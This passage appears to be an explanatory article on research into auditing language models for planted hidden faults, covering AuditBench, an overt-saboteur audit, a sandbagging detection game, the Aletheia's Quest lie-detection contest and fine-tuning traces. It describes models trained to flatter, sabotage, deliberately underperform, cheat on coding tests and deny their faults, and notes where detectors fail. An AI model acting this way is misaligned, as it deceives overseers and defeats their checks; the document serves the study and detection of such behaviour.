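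The 2026 experiment withheld the training data from the auditor to test whether it could find the motive from the activations alone. The new tool uses two more copies of the language model. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction. The auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

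This is the clearest evidence from the game that reading a model's internals can help by itself, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The explanations can also contain invented details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

### AuditBench

A tool that works on one hidden objective may not work on others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the exercise into a repeatable test with 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a public language model. It covers 14 faults, such as constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

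The researchers planted each of 14 faults in two ways, either with conversations that demonstrated it or with invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, with one of two methods. The milder method used examples of good denials, and the stricter one also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model, either through ordinary chat alone or with one of 12 additional tools. It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool. It could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was correct. The table gives some of the overall success rates.

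| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated writing of the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Automated choice of how the answer begins | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, operated by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The first three tools are black-box methods. In the automated versions, another language model writes many varied inputs, and the agent receives all the outputs. Without this automation, the same techniques were no better than chat.

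None of the five white-box tools matched the automated black-box ones, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained with documents and the milder denial training, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With demonstrations instead of documents, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stricter denial training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

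Some tools had large effects on particular faults that the averages don't show. In one version of the model that was sceptical of proposed laws on AI, the agent found the fault in one of 16 attempts by chat and in 15 with automated text completion. It found the fault in eight attempts with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI regulation. For the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped, but the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts with a tool that wrote user messages automatically. The messages often came from imaginary users who mentioned working at Anthropic, which gave the agent something to test.

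Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the scores measure how often an agent finds a fault but not how often it raises a false alarm. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that Llama has faults that nobody planted. An agent that reported one of these would get no credit, much like a TrojAI detector that found a natural weakness in a clean network.

### Good evidence that does not help

While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues separately checked whether the tools' outputs contained useful information about the fault. They found that a tool could do well on this check without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

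One reason was that agents often neglected a tool, such as the manual text-completion tool, which they never used in two thirds of the attempts that offered it. Other tools misled them. Models steered towards "honesty" often reported faults they did not have, and the agents spent their time investigating these.

In other cases, the agent had the right clue but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected test answers without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not check for this kind of cheating.

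A tool's usefulness also varied between faults in a later experiment by Wang and colleagues, who planted biases about patients' race, sex or age in models that answer medical questions. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models. All three white-box tools helped it identify the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. The auditor's success with black-box methods correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Investigators may therefore need access to a model's internals most when its written reasoning contains no clue, but a benchmark in which many models mention their biases would show little of this benefit.

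### Including harmless models

Some exercises also test whether investigators can recognize harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three Claude models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it. They added two harmless models and gave a human auditor two hours to classify all five, with help from an automated agent that had already produced about 2,100 test conversations.

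The auditor classified all five models correctly. Someone who knew that three were saboteurs would have had a one in ten chance of guessing which three. The agent's own reports identified only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but this did not show in the averages because even the harmless models often behaved oddly. The auditor found this sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour. The evidence came from what the models did and wrote, so the exercise did not test white-box tools.

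The UK's AI Security Institute ran a similar game between two internal teams, using models that deliberately underperformed in tests. The team looking for faults tried ten detection methods but could not reliably distinguish these models from harmless ones.

### The Schmidt Sciences competition

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, planned a larger contest between red and blue teams on deception by language models. Its *AI Interpretability* explains that the contest is blinded so that blue teams must show their tools work in practice on deceptive behaviours they do not know about in advance. The programme supports researchers at universities and non-profits.

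The contest, Aletheia's Quest, took place in July 2026. Schmidt Sciences ran it with Cadenza Labs, a lie-detection research group, and NDIF, a Northeastern University service that gives researchers access to large models. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, the call for red teams, raises the question of how much access to weights and activations adds to black-box methods. The call offered each red team $10,000 and up to $2,000 of computing, with another $15,000 for delivering the agreed dataset. Red teams had to keep their data private until after the contest.

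Nine red teams made datasets of true and false statements by language models, according to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026). A statement counted as a lie if the model "believed" it was false, and the organisers judged this from the answers the model gave consistently when nothing pushed it to lie. The organisers assessed blue-team applicants on their members and technical approach. Entrants could join only one team, and the prizes totalled $50,000.

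The contest was only partly blind. Blue teams had sample lies and a leaderboard based on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, but the final ranking uses the average AUC on datasets they never saw. The *Aletheia retrospective*, by a team from the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, reports that 30 teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector. The organisers had not announced the final ranking when the team wrote its account. The table shows the EleutherAI team's leaderboard results and two of the organisers' baselines, as average AUCs over three model families.

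| Method | Access | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline using a judge model | Black-box | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Best baseline probe | White-box | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI | Black-box | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI | White-box | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Another team, SAIN Groningen, overtook EleutherAI on the last day, scoring about 0.95 for black-box and 0.97 for white-box detection. White-box access therefore seems to have added little, especially since EleutherAI's white-box entry was mostly its black-box method with extra signals. Each of the five linear probes the team later tested also gave honest statements higher deception scores than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

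The success of the black-box methods may depend on the kind of lie. Most of the false statements were about general knowledge, which a second language model can check. EleutherAI demonstrated this with 120 trivia questions, half of which the suspect model could answer. The researchers paired every question with the same reply, which said that the model did not know the answer. Three judge models still separated the false denials from the true ones, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question was a better predictor of which denials were false, with an AUC of about 0.82.

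The judge apparently used its own knowledge to estimate what the suspect knew. That would help much less if the suspect misreported its own actions or knew more than the judge. The hidden datasets may include such cases, so white-box methods could rank higher in the final results than on the leaderboard.

### Traces left by fine-tuning

Most of these exercises plant faults by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this can leave an obvious mark on the model's activations, even on text unrelated to the fault. They ran the original and altered models on 10,000 unrelated passages from the web and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. For example, if one activation averages 2.0 in the original model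 and 2.6 in the altered one, its entry in the difference is 0.6.

The researchers translated these differences into words and added them back to the model's activations to see how its writing changed. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and a request for a joke produced text about cakes. An AI agent that had this information and could ask five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models. The best agent without the information identified it in 39%, even with 50 questions.

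Fine-tuning on varied conversations, as developers do to make a chat assistant, left few or no such traces. Minder and colleagues think narrow fine-tuning leaves them because every example has the same subject, so the model learns to represent that subject all the time. In support of this, removing the difference made the altered models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary text. A fault that arises naturally from varied data might leave much fainter traces, in which case these exercises overstate how well white-box tools work.

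Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. In their tests, adding one unrelated example for every ten about the fault greatly reduced the traces, although some models then learned the fault less well. But Szablewski and colleagues found no reliable benefit from mixing unrelated and fault-related text in equal amounts. They looked for the fault in eight pairs of models, using a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing made the fault harder to find in two pairs and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

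Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without a specific need, because it made the written reasoning of their medical models less like the original model's in all six comparisons. They prefer to move the altered weights part of the way back toward their original values. If a weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.60 in the altered model, moving it a fifth of the way back gives 0.58. In one model, the planted bias still appeared about as often after this step, and other behaviour became closer to the original. They have not shown that this step alone makes tests of interpretability tools more realistic.

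The organisers largely accept the criticism. Anthropic concedes that planted behaviours may not resemble real ones, but argues that researchers need a known answer to measure what an audit misses. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that some techniques that made their saboteurs reveal their intentions might fail on more realistic models, though the auditor also found overt sabotage by all three saboteurs. Sheshadri and colleagues reply that nobody knows which training method best imitates the faults of future models, so researchers should test a tool on models trained in many ways. Their own results support this advice, since white-box tools helped most on the models trained with documents. That method also produced 20 of the 33 models in which Minder and colleagues looked for traces.
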